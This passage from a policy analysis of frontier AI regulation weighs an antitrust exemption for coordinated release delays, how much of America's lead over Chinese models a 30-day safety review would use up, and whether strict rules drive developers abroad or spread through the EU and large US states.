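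The bill has two weaknesses. It states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it does not say the same about the exemption for joint delays, which threaten competition more. The purpose test would probably exclude such conduct anyway, but an explicit ban would be safer. The companies' notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller developers might not know that an agreement existed. The department could publish a summary without revealing how to exploit the danger.

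Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. This distrust is a good reason to prefer compulsory examination to a private agreement on pace. If Congress set the minimum and independent examiners checked each company separately, Cedar and Elm would not have to negotiate with each other.

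### How much of a lead a review would use up

A 30-day review could cost Cedar hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, but governments worry more about losing a technological lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, so people often use this figure as a rough measure of America's lead over China. A 30-day wait that applied only to American models would shorten that lead by about a quarter.

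Other measurements suggest a larger lead. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight models*). *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Thirty days would be about 15% of a 6.5-month lead and 12% of an 8-month lead.

The loss grows with each release only if reviews delay work on the next model. If Cedar continues training its next model during the review, every model comes out 30 days late and the lead stays at about three months. If three reviews a year each stop all development, Cedar loses 90 days and most of its lead in the first year.

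Suppose an American model is ready on day 0 and an equally good Chinese one on day 120. The American lead, in days, depends on which models have to wait:

| Rule | Lead in the United States | Lead elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 120 | 120 |
| 30-day wait for American models only | 90 | 90 |
| 30-day wait for American models everywhere, and for foreign models before sale in the United States | 120 | 90 |
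| Testing that ends before the American model is ready | 120 | 120 |

Testing alongside development could therefore avoid the loss entirely. An access rule for foreign models would protect the lead only in the American market, and only against models that companies sell as a service. Americans could still download a Chinese open-weight model from a foreign website.

Delaying the release of an American model might also delay some Chinese models. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chinese developers stay close behind partly by distilling American models. They can't copy a model's answers through a public service until that service launches.

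People disagree about whether protecting a lead in AI justifies compromising safety. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States, and supports strict controls on chip exports for that reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases the risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a country could be better off slowing down even if its rival did not.

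Using one month of a four-month lead for a test seems reasonable if the test can find a serious danger. The other three months would still give defenders time to prepare before foreign developers had a similar model. Waiting a month for an overworked agency to start its review would shorten the lead with no benefit.

### Whether developers leave or the rules spread

Strict rules could lead developers to move abroad, or they could lead foreign companies to follow the same rules. The outcome depends largely on whether a law applies where a company trains its models or where it sells them. The EU's AI Act covers models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a developer that moved its headquarters from Paris to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up its European customers.

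Companies have sometimes withheld products from Europe. In 2024 Meta did not license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to developers based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection rather than safety examinations, but a refusal over examinations would have affected European developers in the same way. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries.

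Evidence also supports the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread through companies that want access to the European market. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main privacy rights to consumers worldwide. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training.

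These cases suggest that a large company will usually adapt to keep a valuable market, but may delay or withhold a product while the rules are unclear. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Cedar would pay it to keep $3 billion in European profits, but a developer that earned $50 million there would leave.

Some parts of a European examination are more likely than others to affect customers elsewhere. Once Cedar has tested a model for EU regulators or secured its weights against theft, customers everywhere benefit, because it would be pointless to protect only the European copy. But Cedar could use strict filters in Europe and looser ones elsewhere. European rules are therefore more likely to improve how a developer trains and secures its models than how it treats customers outside Europe.

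Rules can spread between American states in a similar way. Large states can pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, which OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls "reverse federalism", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A developer might leave a single small state to avoid an audit, but it is unlikely to abandon California, New York and Illinois.
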